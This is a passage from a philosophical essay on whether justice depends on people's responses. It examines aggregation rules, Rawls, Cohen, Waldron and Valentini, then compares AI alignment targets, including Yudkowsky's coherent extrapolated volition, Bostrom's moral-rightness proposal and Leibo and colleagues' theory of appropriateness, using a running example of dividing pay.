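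Requiring unanimity would give the 20 a veto over the ban and the 80 a veto over its repeal, so neither the ban nor its repeal would be just. The theorist could put some rights beyond the reach of any majority, but she would then have to find a source for those rights other than the majority. She could instead disqualify the 80, as Rawls's standard disqualifies the nobleman who discounts his serfs' interests, but she would again be assuming that everyone is owed equal consideration.

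Less dramatic cases raise the same question. The views Ana, Ben and Cal already hold produce different results under three different rules. Taking the median of their figures gives X 60, voting on P and Q gives X 70, and voting on pairs of divisions produces no winner. Someone has to say which of these is *the* collective judgement.

One could argue for the median because it limits the influence of extremists, or for votes on principles because an institution owes people coherent reasons. When there are two options, one could also argue for majority rule because it disappoints the fewest people. But if people have more at stake in some decisions than in others, that last argument favours giving them extra votes in proportion to their stakes, which would give X and Y, who have the most to gain or lose, more say than the disinterested judges. These are all moral reasons, and people who disagree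 about justice may well disagree about them too.

### Voting on the rule

Letting the respondents choose the rule, which might seem fairer, would require a rule for making that choice, and then a rule for choosing *that* rule. Charles Plott says in *Individual Choice of a Political-Economic Process* that the problem has "the flavor of an infinite regress".

One way to stop the regress is to look for a voting rule that no alternative would beat in a vote held under the rule itself. Barberà and Jackson, in *Choosing How to Choose*, call such a rule self-stable. They studied rules that differ in how large a majority a change requires, and found situations in which no self-stable rule exists.

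More than one voting rule can also pass the test of self-approval. Suppose 60 people out of 100 want to decide things by simple majority and 40 want to require two-thirds. If simple majority is already the rule, it survives. If the two-thirds rule is already in force, it survives too, because 60 votes aren't enough to replace it. Dictatorship also passes a test of this kind if the dictator wants to keep it, so self-approval is no better a test for voting rules than it was for methods of reflection.

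Dietrich, in *How to reach legitimate decisions when the procedure is controversial*, tries to avoid the second vote altogether. Each person names the rule that he or she thinks right, and we apply every one of these rules to the original judgements. The group then adopts the result that the largest number of them produce. Suppose Ana thinks the median is the right rule, Cal the mean, and Ben majority votes on P and Q. The first two rules give X 60 and Ben's gives X 70, so the group adopts 60 without having agreed on a rule. (Ana's rule gives X more than she thinks X is due, but she was asked which rule is right, not which one she would profit from or agree with.)

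Dietrich's method can settle a dispute that a vote on rules would leave in a three-way tie. But it is itself a rule, which takes one favourite procedure from each person and counts them all equally. He derives it from the premise that a group's own views about procedure should decide how it combines its judgements, so that "if the group wants a monarchy it gets a monarchy". He presents this premise as an assumption that one could plausibly reject. He also concedes that if we knew more about people's views, such as which procedure each thinks worst, there would again be several plausible ways to combine them.

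The regress is less of a problem for a committee than for a theory of justice. A committee can start with whatever rule is already in force. It also wouldn't have to keep voting forever, since hardly anyone has a view about rules for choosing rules for choosing rules. But a response-dependent theorist claims that a division is just *because* a certain rule selects it. People's use of the rule doesn't explain why its results determine what is just, and when respondents run out of opinions about rules, the theorist has no more responses to appeal to.

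As with the choice of respondents, she could stop the regress by simply accepting a moral claim, such as that each respondent's judgement should count equally. That would rule out letting Ben decide alone, but the median, the mean and votes on P and Q all count the respondents equally. To conclude that X is due 60 rather than 70, she needs a further reason to prefer one of these rules, and Ben may reject that reason as firmly as he rejects the figure.

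## Principles and procedures that people who disagree could accept

Ben would have less reason to complain about a rule that followed from terms he, Ana and Cal could all accept. Philosophers in the social contract tradition look for such terms instead of adding up people's judgements. Rawls's original position is the best-known attempt to find them.

### The original position

Rawls imagines free and equal people choosing, once and for all, the principles that will govern their society's main institutions. They are rational in the economist's sense of taking effective means to their ends, and they are not concerned with one another's interests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* entry, he later described them as trustees, each doing the best she can for the citizen she represents.

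A "veil of ignorance" hides from the parties anything they could use to tilt the principles in their own favour. They don't know their class, wealth, race, sex, intelligence or strength. Nor do they know their religion, what they want from life, or their society's history and wealth. They do know the general findings of economics, psychology and other sciences, and that, whoever they turn out to be, they will want "primary goods" such as liberties, opportunities, income and the social bases of self-respect.

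They choose from a list of traditional conceptions of justice, including utilitarianism. Rawls argued that they would pick two principles:

1. Everyone has an equal right to the most extensive set of basic liberties that is compatible with the same liberties for all.
2. Social and economic inequalities are just only if everyone has a fair chance of reaching the better positions, and only if the inequalities benefit the least advantaged as much as possible. (The second half is the difference principle.)

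Liberty has priority, so a government may not restrict free speech to make people richer. The parties reject utilitarianism because it could require some people to live worse lives so that others gain more, and any of them might be among the losers. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Constructivism* gives the rule behind this reasoning, which is to choose, under uncertainty, the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

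These principles apply to a society's basic institutions, so Rawls wouldn't have used them to divide 100 units between X and Y. He warned that intuitions about handing out goods to particular people may be a poor guide to designing a society. But Ana, Ben and Cal could have the same disagreement about a law. Suppose half of a country's workers are like X and half like Y, and people produce more when they are paid more for doing so.

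| Pay law | Each worker like X gets | Each worker like Y gets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares (Ana) | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Reward for effort (Cal) | 78 | 52 | 65 |
| Reward for output (Ben) | 98 | 42 | 70 |

On these figures the difference principle favours Cal's law, because the worse-off workers get 52 under it. (Rawls would assess all the institutions together, not one law at a time.) But Cal supports the law because he thinks effort deserves a reward, whereas the parties would switch to equal shares if the worse-off workers got 49 instead of 52.

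The original position avoids the disagreement because nobody in it appeals to a conviction about desert. The parties have the same information and the same kind of motive, so the same choice is rational for all of them. But disagreement returns when theorists ask how to describe the choice. The economist John Harsanyi argued that people behind a veil would maximise average utility, which would favour Ben's law if the units in the table measured utility. Amartya Sen doubted that the parties would agree on any one set of principles.

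### Is the original position response-dependent?

Rawls's theory can be made to resemble the basic formula. Let x be a principle, S the parties, R their choice and C the veil of ignorance. The principle is then correct because the parties would choose it. But they choose by calculating what serves their own interests, whereas a considered judgement is a moral judgement made by real people.

The theorist uses considered judgements earlier, when designing the original position. Rawls sought reflective equilibrium here too. He began with weak conditions that most people accept, such as a ban on tailoring principles to one's own case, and asked which principles would follow. If those principles clashed with his considered judgements about justice, he could revise either the judgements or the design of the original position.

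If these convictions are evidence about which choice situation is right, the original position isn't response-dependent in the sense that matters here. If they *make* it right, the original position is indirectly response-dependent, and its results depend on whose convictions the theorist uses. Reynolds, in *Luck Egalitarianism or Self-Ownership*, notes that people who think we own our talents would let the bargainers know what talents they have. The talented could then veto heavy redistribution, much as the unlucky can veto inequality in Rawls's version. Ben might reach reflective equilibrium with that design, and Ana with Rawls's.

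Rawls denied that considered judgements constitute what is just. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Political Philosophy* (2024) quotes his remark that objectivity rules out supposing that we, or a group, can make something just by thinking it so. He also held that the theorist constructs only the principles. The procedure is "simply laid out", starting from an ideal of citizens as free and equal and of society as fair cooperation.

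Even the parties' choice may contribute less to justifying the principles than it seems to. David Hume objected to earlier contract theories that the reasons for an agreement justify the result, and the agreement adds nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Original Position* answers that a proof needs rules of inference as well as axioms, and that the agreement plays a similar role by connecting moral reasons with principles. This is a fair defence of the device, but it brings Rawls no closer to response-dependence, since nobody thinks rules of inference make theorems true through people's responses.

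### The same principles for different reasons

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls no longer hoped that the citizens of a free society would share a whole moral outlook. If people may think, speak and worship as they like, they will go on disagreeing about religion and philosophy, even when they are all sincere and intelligent. Rawls therefore gave up trying to base politics on the whole truth about ethics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the problem as a trilemma, because a society can't do so while also protecting freedom of thought, speech and worship and uniting its members around shared political values.

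His alternative was an overlapping consensus, in which people with different outlooks support the same political principles, each for their own reasons. Valentini gives an example in *Justice, Disagreement, and Democracy*. Atheists and Catholics typically agree that torturing convicted criminals is unjust, but atheists appeal to the interests of beings that can suffer, and Catholics to the belief that God made human beings in his image.

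Rawls called the ideal case full reflective equilibrium. Each citizen has reached a wide equilibrium, all have arrived at the same conception of political justice, and everybody knows this. A response-dependent theorist should find this attractive, because it would satisfy even a requirement of unanimity without anyone having to convert anyone else. Such agreement is also more stable than a truce, since people who support a principle for their own moral reasons won't abandon it as soon as they have enough supporters to win.

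Many countries do have a consensus on torture or religious freedom. Reynolds accepts broad agreement about civil and political liberties but denies that it extends to economic ones. His main evidence is the dispute between Rawls and the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick. They agreed that nobody earns their talents or upbringing. Rawls treated the distribution of talents as in some respects a common asset, from which the talented may gain only in ways that also help the less fortunate. Nozick saw no reason why talents should belong to the community, which hadn't earned them either. He thought people could be entitled to things they don't deserve, provided they hadn't taken them from anybody.

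Reynolds thinks ordinary intuitions support both sides. If a restaurant gives six friends a leftover pizza with six slices, each should get one. But if one of five friends walking down the street finds a 20-dollar note, it isn't obvious that he must share it. Ana thinks X's better machine is like the pizza, while Ben thinks it is like the banknote. Neither has made a factual mistake, and their disagreement seems at least as deep as one about God.

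Political liberals can reply that "reasonable" is a technical term. In Rawls's sense, reasonable citizens regard one another as free and equal, and are willing to propose fair terms of cooperation and keep to them. Jonathan Quong adds that when such people disagree about justice, they still argue from these shared premises, whereas a believer and an atheist may share no premises about salvation.

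This shows that the two kinds of disagreement differ, but it doesn't show that people can resolve their disagreement about justice. Ben regards X and Y as free and equal, and thinks equal treatment means letting each keep what he or she produces. If he counts as reasonable, then reasonable people disagree about pay. If he doesn't, the theorist gets agreement by excluding him for his view of justice, which is what Reynolds accuses political liberals of doing. Rawls himself went some way towards accepting the objection. He left the difference principle out of what he called the constitutional essentials, partly because questions about economic inequality are so open to reasonable disagreement.

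### Cohen on facts and principles

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen attacked theories like Rawls's on different grounds. Crooked Timber's *Cohen on Rescuing Justice from the Facts (ch.6)* (2009) reports that he defines a principle as a general directive about what agents ought or ought not to do, and a fact as any truth, other than a principle, that someone might reasonably think supports a principle. Cohen argues that a fact can support a principle only because of a further principle that doesn't depend on that fact.

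Ronzoni and Valentini, in *On the Meta-ethical Status of Constructivism*, set out his example:

1. Someone thinks we should keep our promises, because people can safely pursue their projects only when others keep promises.
2. That fact supports promise-keeping only if we ought to help people pursue their projects. Someone could believe that we ought to do so whether or not promises help.
3. If she is asked why we ought to help with projects, she may cite another fact, that people need projects to be happy. That fact matters only if we ought to promote happiness.
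4. The principle that we ought to promote happiness may not rest on any fact at all.

Cohen thought the sequence must end somewhere. Few people believe that it contains infinitely many principles, and a person who could never finish it wouldn't know why she held her principles. It can't end with a fact, because we could ask why that fact matters. So anyone who bases a principle on facts is committed to at least one principle that doesn't rest on any facts.

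Facts about how people would respond are facts in Cohen's sense. Suppose a theorist says that employers ought to reward effort but not luck, because all the respondents would judge this to be just if they reflected calmly and with good information. By Cohen's reasoning, she must also hold that employers ought to follow whatever principles those respondents would judge to be just in those conditions. She could accept this further principle before finding out what they would judge. If she defends it by saying that the respondents would endorse it too, she restarts the regress that arose over the choice of respondents. The authority of their responses in those conditions therefore can't ultimately rest on another of their responses.

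She could answer that her formula explains what justice is, as a chemist explains what water is, and that it needs no further principle because it isn't a directive. This is a good answer but an incomplete one, because the employer can still ask why he ought to do what is just in this sense. Michael Smith could tell him that he would want to if he were fully rational, but that reply relies on the hope that fully rational people would converge in their desires.

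Or she could stop the regress, as before, by accepting one principle that doesn't depend on responses, namely the principle that gives responses their authority. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many constructivists similarly grant that a principle about how to reason underlies the original position, and say that Rawls never denied this when he called the first principles of justice dependent on facts. Cohen's argument is compatible with such a limited theory, because it rules out only the view that responses explain every principle, including the principle that we should defer to them.

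Cohen's second complaint was that Rawls's parties choose rules for running a society and mistake them for justice. Suppose justice requires talented people to work hard without asking for extra pay. A constructivist may reject this requirement because nobody can easily check who is meeting it, and citizens need public standards that they can see one another meeting. Cohen replied that a duty may be hard to check and still be a duty of justice. The two sides may simply be using "justice" in the two senses that Johannsen distinguished, Rawls for the final verdict on institutions and Cohen for one value among several.

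### A reply from ignorance

Ronzoni and Valentini accept that justification has to end in a principle that doesn't depend on facts. They deny that it has to be a moral principle about how to act, because it could be a principle about how to build a theory. In their sequence, which they present in the opposite order, only the first step depends on no fact:

1. We shouldn't build theories on assumptions that go beyond what we can plausibly claim to know.
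2. Nobody has a compelling proof that independent moral facts exist, or that they don't.
3. So we shouldn't put forward principles whose validity rests on such facts.
4. A suitable procedure of construction is the best way to justify principles without them.
5. So we ought to act on the principles that this procedure yields.

One argument starts with three people who have to live together. One wants a hierarchy, the second wants more for people with ginger hair and the third wants equality. None can prove the others wrong. If one proposes that a man called Rex should decide everything, the others have no reason to agree, because they have no reason to believe that Rex knows better. On this view, the only way forward that isn't irrational is to find principles that all three could accept. Reasoning without knowing who is right would then require treating people as free and equal, even before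 any appeal to this as a moral ideal.

The difficult step is from ignorance to equality. If I can't prove my view, I should hold it less confidently, but people act on unproved beliefs all the time, even when their actions affect others. I seem to need the further premise that I owe you a justification before I can conclude that I may not impose my view on you, and Cohen would call that premise a moral principle. Ronzoni and Valentini concede that they have only sketched how principles of action could come from principles of method, and that several procedures fit their sequence. They expect these procedures all to forbid torture for fun but to give different answers to other questions, and pay could easily be one of them.

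Ronzoni and Valentini's reply wouldn't help a response-dependent theorist much even if it succeeded. They offer a way of justifying principles while we don't know whether independent moral facts exist, a question on which they are agnostic. The theorist claims to know what makes things just, which is the kind of claim that Ronzoni and Valentini, in their first step, tell people to avoid.

### Deciding without agreeing

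The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron turned from shared principles to shared procedures in *Law and Disagreement* (1999). A country can't have two pay laws at once, so its citizens need a common decision however much they disagree. Waldron argued that they would need one even if there were objective truths about justice. If pay should in fact reward effort, legislators can still only act on their beliefs about it, and Ana's supporters also believe they are right. People have no agreed way of checking who is right, though they do for many questions in science. Handing the matter to judges doesn't avoid the problem, since judges also disagree about rights and settle their disagreements by voting.

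Waldron concluded that citizens should decide such questions democratically, and he opposed letting courts overrule them. But disagreement alone doesn't justify this conclusion, because people also disagree about procedures. Valentini reports that some of Waldron's critics think he can't defend democracy against people who reject it unless he appeals to some prior principle of justice.

Valentini's own defence depends on what people disagree about. Disagreement is *thin* when they agree about what would make a claim about justice true, and *thick* when they disagree about that too. If everyone accepted that just policies maximise average utility, a dispute about taxes would be thin. If some citizens think justice depends on God's commands, others on utility and others on what the parties in Rawls's original position would choose, their disagreement is thick. She calls either kind reasonable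 when the rival views are compatible with equal respect for persons and don't rest on obvious factual errors.

| | Thin disagreement | Thick disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Can people agree on who the experts are? | Yes, at least in principle | No |
| Is majority voting a good way to find the truth? | Perhaps, if knowledge is widely spread | Nobody can show this to everyone's satisfaction |
| Does sharing power help to prevent abuses? | Yes | Yes |
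| Does justice itself require democracy? | No | Yes |

When disagreement is thin, democracy is only a means. For example, friends who have to split a long restaurant bill quickly should let the one who is best at arithmetic do it, and this insults nobody. But when disagreement about justice is thick, nobody can show the others that he is the better judge of it. A government that simply imposed one contestable view would fail to treat those who disagree as people who can reason about justice. Valentini concludes that equal respect then requires discussion followed by a vote in which everyone has an equal say.

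Ana, Ben and Cal's disagreement is thick by this test, since they differ over what makes a division just. If a response-dependent theorist persuaded everybody, including about who the respondents are and how they must reflect, the disagreement would become thin, because the three would then be arguing about what those respondents would judge after reflecting in that way. Psychologists might be the experts on that, and Valentini's reason for thinking that justice itself requires a vote would no longer apply.

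She also considers why people shouldn't draw lots instead, since that treats everyone equally too. A coin toss about abortion would ignore the reasons both sides had given. A vote after discussion selects the view that the largest number of people accept, which she thinks is as near as a real society can get to justifying its decisions to everyone. This argument is more convincing for a majority of 90 per cent than for one of 51 per cent. With more than two options, the voting problems that Condorcet and Arrow identified return, and she allows that lotteries might do better where people vote strategically.

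In *The labors of justice*, Howard builds a different argument on a passing remark of Waldron's. Everyone has a duty to help bring about just institutions, and the state organises how people carry out that duty, so everyone should have a say in what the state does. Excluding someone is insulting because it implies that justice is none of her business. But if the purpose of the vote is to achieve justice, citizens should be willing to hand over decisions that others would make better, as many countries do by letting central banks set interest rates. Howard therefore treats democracy as a default that citizens may set aside when doing so serves justice, but should be able to restore.

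### Just outcomes and legitimate decisions

In 2009 Swiss voters banned the building of minarets. Many people thought the ban unjust, and it would be strange to tell them they were wrong because a majority had voted for it. Some theorists say that, within constitutional limits, a democratic vote *makes* its result just. Valentini finds this coherent but hard to believe, because it would leave citizens with nothing to disagree about before the vote. She thinks it plausible only for minor matters, such as whether a town should build a football pitch or a tennis court.

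A vote can make a decision legitimate, whether or not the decision is just. A decision is legitimate if officials may enforce it and it gives people some reason to obey, even if a different decision would have been better. If parliament passes Cal's pay law after a fair debate, Ana can consistently think it unjust, comply with it and campaign for its repeal, because what workers are due is a separate question from who may settle the law.

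Legitimacy also provides a reason to choose one figure for X from the range between 50 and 70, which the partial standard of justice did not. If X, Y and their colleagues vote for 60 by a procedure that they all accept, the employer has a good reason to pay 60, even though the vote doesn't show that X is due 60 or make it true.

Most people would say that some results are illegitimate even if a majority votes for them. In the town where 80 adults sincerely vote to stop the other 20 from owning land because of their ancestry, everyone has a vote and the majority wins. Valentini would not let a majority override certain rights, including rights to subsistence, education, bodily integrity, freedom of thought and movement, and equality before the law. The land ban violates equality before the law. She thinks a state that denied people such rights couldn't justify itself to them, however it reached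 its decisions.

Waldron rejects bills of rights of this kind because people disagree about rights as much as about anything else. For example, defenders of the minaret ban said that it left Muslims free to worship, so both sides could claim to respect religious freedom, and somebody had to decide what that freedom includes. Such disagreement is a serious problem in borderline cases, but it is no reason to let the 80 keep their ban. A fair procedure may also need to protect groups that lose every time. Ben Saunders, whom Valentini cites, has suggested that lotteries could be fairer than majority rule in such cases.

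These limits rest on equal respect, which people could also dispute. Valentini offers three answers without choosing between them. The first is that there is enough evidence to regard the principle as true, since all the main moral codes include some form of it and the exceptions usually depend on factual mistakes. The second is that the principle is part of the method of reasoning about norms, as in her paper with Ronzoni. The third is that western liberals are so committed to it that they can't think about justice without it. A response-dependent theorist might prefer the third answer, because it appeals only to people's convictions. But the 80 landowners don't share that conviction, so this answer gives them no reason of their own to lift the ban.

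## Extrapolated human values as a goal for AI

Firth and Smith used idealised people to explain moral claims, but neither had a way to find out in detail what such people would want. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the American AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed using an AI to find out. He had in mind an AI far more intelligent than any human, which could rewrite its own program and reshape the world. Its designers would have to choose an alignment target, meaning what the AI should act in accordance with, and a careless choice could be fatal. For example, an AI that learned to make people smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

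He also opposed giving the AI a short list of moral principles. Interracial marriage would have horrified most Americans of 1800, including most abolitionists, and an AI that enforced their principles forever would have banned it. Our own principles may contain similar mistakes.

Yudkowsky's argument for consulting everyone resembles Rawls's veil of ignorance. Suppose a man called Dennis thinks it only fair that he should own the world. Yudkowsky asks third parties whether he should listen to Dennis, but he deletes each adviser's name from their advice before reading it, so that nobody can nominate themselves. He also asks what he would tell al-Qaeda programmers about to build such an AI. He would want them to distrust their present opinions and include the whole world, so he thinks he should do the same.

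### What people would wish

Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would respect his decision but not what Yudkowsky calls his volition. The coherent extrapolated volition of humanity is what we would want if we knew more, thought faster, were more like the people we hope to be and had grown up further together, to the extent that our wishes would then agree.

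| Part of the definition | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Knew more | Fred would ask for box B if he knew where the diamond was |
| Thought faster | With another week's thought, someone might find a simpler way to get what she wants |
| Were more the people we wished we were | Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but hopes to become someone who doesn't hate, so killing Steve isn't part of his volition |
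| Had grown up further together | The machine predicts how people would influence one another, instead of imagining each person alone in a padded cell |
| The extrapolation converges | Where humanity might develop in several directions, the machine keeps the options open |
| Our wishes cohere | The machine acts on strong, clear agreement that no strong opposition offsets |
| Extrapolated and interpreted as we wish | People's own wishes determine which of their desires count, and whether something else should replace the whole process |

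In the basic formula, x is anything the machine might do. The respondents S are the human beings alive when the machine starts, who may then decide whether to include others, such as chimpanzees. The response R is a wish, and the conditions C are that the respondents know more, think more and have grown further together. The requirement that wishes cohere serves as an aggregation rule.

Yudkowsky's proposal lacks the "and because", however. He wrote that the result would have "no moral authority" and that nobody would have to change an opinion to fit it. He was choosing a goal for a machine rather than explaining what makes things right, so Enoch's challenge to idealisation is less of a problem for him than for Smith.

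If people's wishes set the conditions, the regress that Carlsmith described could follow. Yudkowsky avoids it by fixing the first step. The machine works out what standard of wisdom people would choose if they knew more and thought faster, then what those wiser people would choose, and continues until the answers settle. The programmers still choose the first step, and Yudkowsky admitted that different first steps might lead to different final answers. He accepted this, provided that people ended up somewhere good to live. Ana and Ben might object if one starting point led to a world of equal shares and another to a world where pay depends on output.

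### Wishes and injustice

Ben judged an equal split unfair to X but hoped it would stand, because Y supports a sick father. If everyone had both reactions after extrapolation, the AI would leave the equal split in place although everyone judged it unjust. An AI could therefore do exactly what humanity wishes while an injustice continues.

Yudkowsky described worse cases. If 80 per cent of people were still selfish after extrapolation, they might allow anyone with enough computing power to create conscious beings and torture them, since the rule would not harm the selfish majority. Or they might exclude the other 20 per cent from the process, much as the 80 adults in the earlier example stopped 20 of their neighbours from owning land. He called this "a real possibility", but refused to write a bill of rights into the machine because he expected to get at least three rights in ten wrong.

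As a safeguard, he considered a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the predicted outcome and either approve it or switch the machine off. He also said he would decline to help with certain things even if humanity coherently wanted them. These precautions are sensible, but they rely on somebody's present judgement about what is acceptable, which extrapolation was supposed to improve on. A Last Judge who shared the majority's prejudices would let the exclusion go ahead.

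A designer could replace wishes with considered judgements and tell the machine to do what people would judge just. That would deal with Ben's mixed feelings about Y, but it wouldn't resolve his disagreement with Ana.

### An AI that runs the payroll

Suppose the employer hands the payroll to an AI with Yudkowsky's goal, and people's wishes about pay do follow their judgements about justice. As with the partial standard, agreement among extrapolated people rules out any figure for X below 50 or above 70, but it doesn't select a figure within that range.

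Yudkowsky wanted coherence to depend on how strong and clear people's wishes are as well as how many people have them, rather than on a simple majority. A strong, clear wish of 10 per cent of humanity might therefore offset a weak, confused wish of 60 per cent. He gave no formula. If the machine multiplied the number of people by the strength of their wish, the 10 per cent would prevail once their wish was more than six times as strong. The machine would need a common scale for measuring strength, and Ben's side could win by caring more about pay than Ana's, even though caring more doesn't make someone a better judge of it.

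He also wanted it to be easier to stop the machine than to direct it. Suppose our distant future selves would probably place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. He thought this would be a good reason to stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but a poor reason to fill our lives with them. This caution makes sense when doing nothing is harmless. But people object to every figure for X. If their objections are enough to block a figure, the machine does nothing, and the money still ends up divided in some way.

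| What happens if the machine doesn't act | X gets | Y gets | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| An existing equal split continues | 50 | 50 | Y, according to Ben and Cal |
| Existing pay by output continues | 70 | 30 | X, according to Ana and Cal |
| The employer holds the money until people agree | 0 | 0 | The employer |

All three count as leaving things alone. Even a short delay isn't neutral if Y can't pay this month's rent. When wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, Yudkowsky would have the machine leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down. That caution is wise if the machine might otherwise do something terrible to the whole world, but a programmer has no more right than Ana to set X's pay.

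Later in the same essay he reconsidered these rules about agreement, and thought they might belong in the world people ended up choosing but not necessarily in the machine's first program, because a rule that requires compromise is very hard to remove once it is in force. If the first program left these rules out, a side that won strongly enough could rewrite the whole process. That makes a bad rule easier to replace, but the machine still needs some rule for counting people's wishes about rules.

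### Reasons to expect less conflict

A machine with this goal might leave pay alone, since Yudkowsky hoped it would set a few simple background rules rather than manage individual lives. In *The goal should be to cause the future to be great*, a defender of the proposal expects people to converge on large questions, such as whether slavery is wrong. Where they differ, as over chocolate and vanilla ice cream, individuals can choose different lives for themselves. But X and Y can't each choose a division, because they share one sum of money. Background rules also affect pay, for instance by determining who owns the better machine.

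In *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Sarma (2017) points out that the goal requires outcomes that satisfy people, not agreement about everything. Whether such outcomes are possible depends partly on resources. If two people each want an apple, they conflict if there is one apple but not if there are two.

A very capable AI might produce so much that both X and Y had all they needed. That would matter a great deal to Y, but it wouldn't settle what is just, because Ben thinks X is due more *than Y*. If the firm's output grew from 100 units to 100,000, he and Ana would still disagree about how to divide it.

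Yudkowsky expected extrapolation to remove many conflicts, since people often disagree because of factual mistakes, poor reasoning or impulses they would rather not have. He also thought that hatreds tend to cancel out, because each side hates the other, while the goodwill of people like Gandhi and Martin Luther King adds up. This hope is plausible for feuds between peoples, but it has little bearing on Ana and Ben, who know the same facts and hate nobody.

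He accepted that humanity might want nothing coherent, and said that the machine must not force an answer. But he would let it extrapolate further, or try a second order of evaluation, to see whether agreement appeared. He limited this search to a few options and suggested a Last Judge to check the result. These limits make it harder for programmers to search for an outcome they like, but they don't justify giving conditions that happen to produce agreement more authority than conditions that don't.

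### A fixed standard of right

Four years later, in *The Meaning of Right*, Yudkowsky turned to what moral words mean. He starts with a simple planning machine that labels actions according to whether they lead to a child's survival. The label exists only in the machine's program, but it is a fact about the world that some actions save the child and others don't. On his view, human moral thinking is a vastly larger computation of the same kind, and "right" refers to that computation, though nobody can write it all down. It covers whether anyone died, whether people are happy and in control of their lives, and whether the outcome is just, among other things. It also includes the arguments that would change our minds if we heard them.

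He explains the reference by comparing two ways of using the word "sexy". It can take two inputs, an admirer and the person admired, so that who counts as sexy depends on the admirer. Or it can refer to one particular standard and take only the person admired. He uses "right" in the second way. If someone slipped him a pill that made him want to kill people, killing wouldn't become right, because the word would still refer to the standard he has now.

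This resembles how Wiggins and Lewis tie the standard to people's actual responses. It also explains how people can be wrong about justice, since they can misapply a standard they can't fully state.

Yudkowsky imagines three people who find a pie. He says that all of them will think of taking a third each, and that this is still what fairness means even if one of them is a psychopath who demands the whole pie. But nobody in his story baked the pie. If one of the three had, Ben would want the baker to get more, and Ana might not.

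Ana and Ben may mean the same standard by "just". If so, at least one of them has misapplied it, and a machine able to carry out the computation could be used to find out who. Or they may mean different standards, in which case both speak truly and it is again hard to say what they disagree about. Yudkowsky leaves open which of these is the case. He thinks that shared human psychology gives "much cause to hope for overlap" among people whose brains work normally, but he says only that two people's views might be much closer after a million years of thought.

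So even if each speaker's words refer to a fixed standard, there may be no single standard for the employer to apply. There may not be one for Ben either, if the order in which he hears arguments affects which ones would change his mind.

### Telling the machine to do what is right

The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed a more direct goal in a 2014 book about machines more intelligent than people. According to *Superintelligence* (2020), a reader's summary of the relevant chapter, his "moral rightness" proposal would tell the AI to do what is morally right and rely on its superior intelligence to work out what that is.

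Bostrom's proposal differs from extrapolated volition if some moral truths wouldn't persuade people. Yudkowsky argued that his method already covers any moral argument so evident that everyone who heard it with an open mind would accept it. But suppose X is really due 63 and Ana would reject this figure however long she reflected. Bostrom's machine would pay X 63 if it discovered this fact, while Yudkowsky's would still have to take Ana's opposition into account.

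Whether the more direct goal helps depends on what justice is. If facts about justice are independent of our responses, the machine might find them, and human disagreement would show only that some people are wrong. But people would struggle to tell whether the machine had discovered such a fact or malfunctioned, since they normally test claims about justice against their considered judgements, and those judgements conflict here. If a response-dependent account is correct, the designers have left the machine to work out whose responses count, under what conditions and by what rule.

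There may also be no answer that is true for everyone. Bostrom suggested that a machine that concluded this could fall back on extrapolated volition or shut itself down. In the payroll case, the first option leads back to the range from 50 to 70, and the second leaves X and Y with whatever they get by default.

### Planning for lasting disagreement

In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, think it is a mistake to look for a hidden goal that all humanity shares. They object that extrapolated volition treats every moral disagreement as the result of misunderstanding, too little thought or impulses that our best selves would reject. Following Walzer, they hold that each culture has its own detailed morality, and that its members can't easily tell which parts outsiders share.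 They also hold that a morality that pleased everybody would have very little content.

A year later, in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing... quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) called the assumption they reject the "Axiom of Rational Convergence". They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace and still have a consistent geometry. Their examples of lasting disagreement include whether fairness requires equal shares or shares based on need, effort or rank.

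Their description isn't entirely fair to Yudkowsky, who thought it quite unlikely that one unifying moral theory exists and planned for the possibility that people's wishes wouldn't cohere. In 2024 they also read his al-Qaeda story as ending in agreement on a single extrapolated volition, but he wrote that he didn't know whether such cautious rivals would have anything left to fight over. They have a better objection about priority, arguing that even a cautious version of his proposal treats what idealised people would want as more authoritative than what actual people say.

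Leibo and colleagues would have designers ask how people can live together. In their view, societies hold together through courts, legislatures, negotiation and habits of compromise, not shared values. An AI should behave *appropriately*, which means following the norms of the setting it is in. In the 2025 paper they recommend four things:

- giving AI systems more information about their setting
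- letting communities adjust the systems they use
- updating the systems continually from people's approval and disapproval
- dividing authority among users, developers, platforms and regulators.

The payroll AI in a commune could then pay everyone equally, while one in a town where people see wages as a return for output could pay X 70. This works no better than Walzer's shared meanings when people within one workplace disagree. Under the proposal, their dispute would go to a union negotiation or a court, which might well produce a figure that X and Y could accept. That would help make the decision legitimate, but the figure could still be unjust.

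Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that what is appropriate doesn't neatly match what is morally good, and that people once considered slavery appropriate. They also cite research showing that women volunteer and get asked to do unrewarding tasks at work more often than men. An AI that learned an office's norms from approval and disapproval might keep giving those tasks to women.

Leibo and colleagues compare society to a patchwork quilt and answer the charge of relativism by saying that a quilt needs sound stitching whatever its pattern. Communities may shape their own AI systems but must respect "broader societal constraints", and the company that supplies the underlying model keeps basic safety limits in place. Somebody has to decide what those constraints are, and people with different views of justice will disagree about them.

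Preventing conflict isn't a neutral aim either. The town that bans 20 of its adults from owning land could be stable if the 20 are too weak to resist, and Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that stability can rest on coercion or inertia. They want societies to keep the losers from each decision engaged, but this gives the other 80 little reason to compromise with people who can't disrupt anything. Anyone who objects to a peaceful ban has to say that the 20 are owed equal treatment, which the 80 deny. The dispute about justice is then about the limits on what communities may choose, instead of the AI's goal.

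### A floor that wishes can't override

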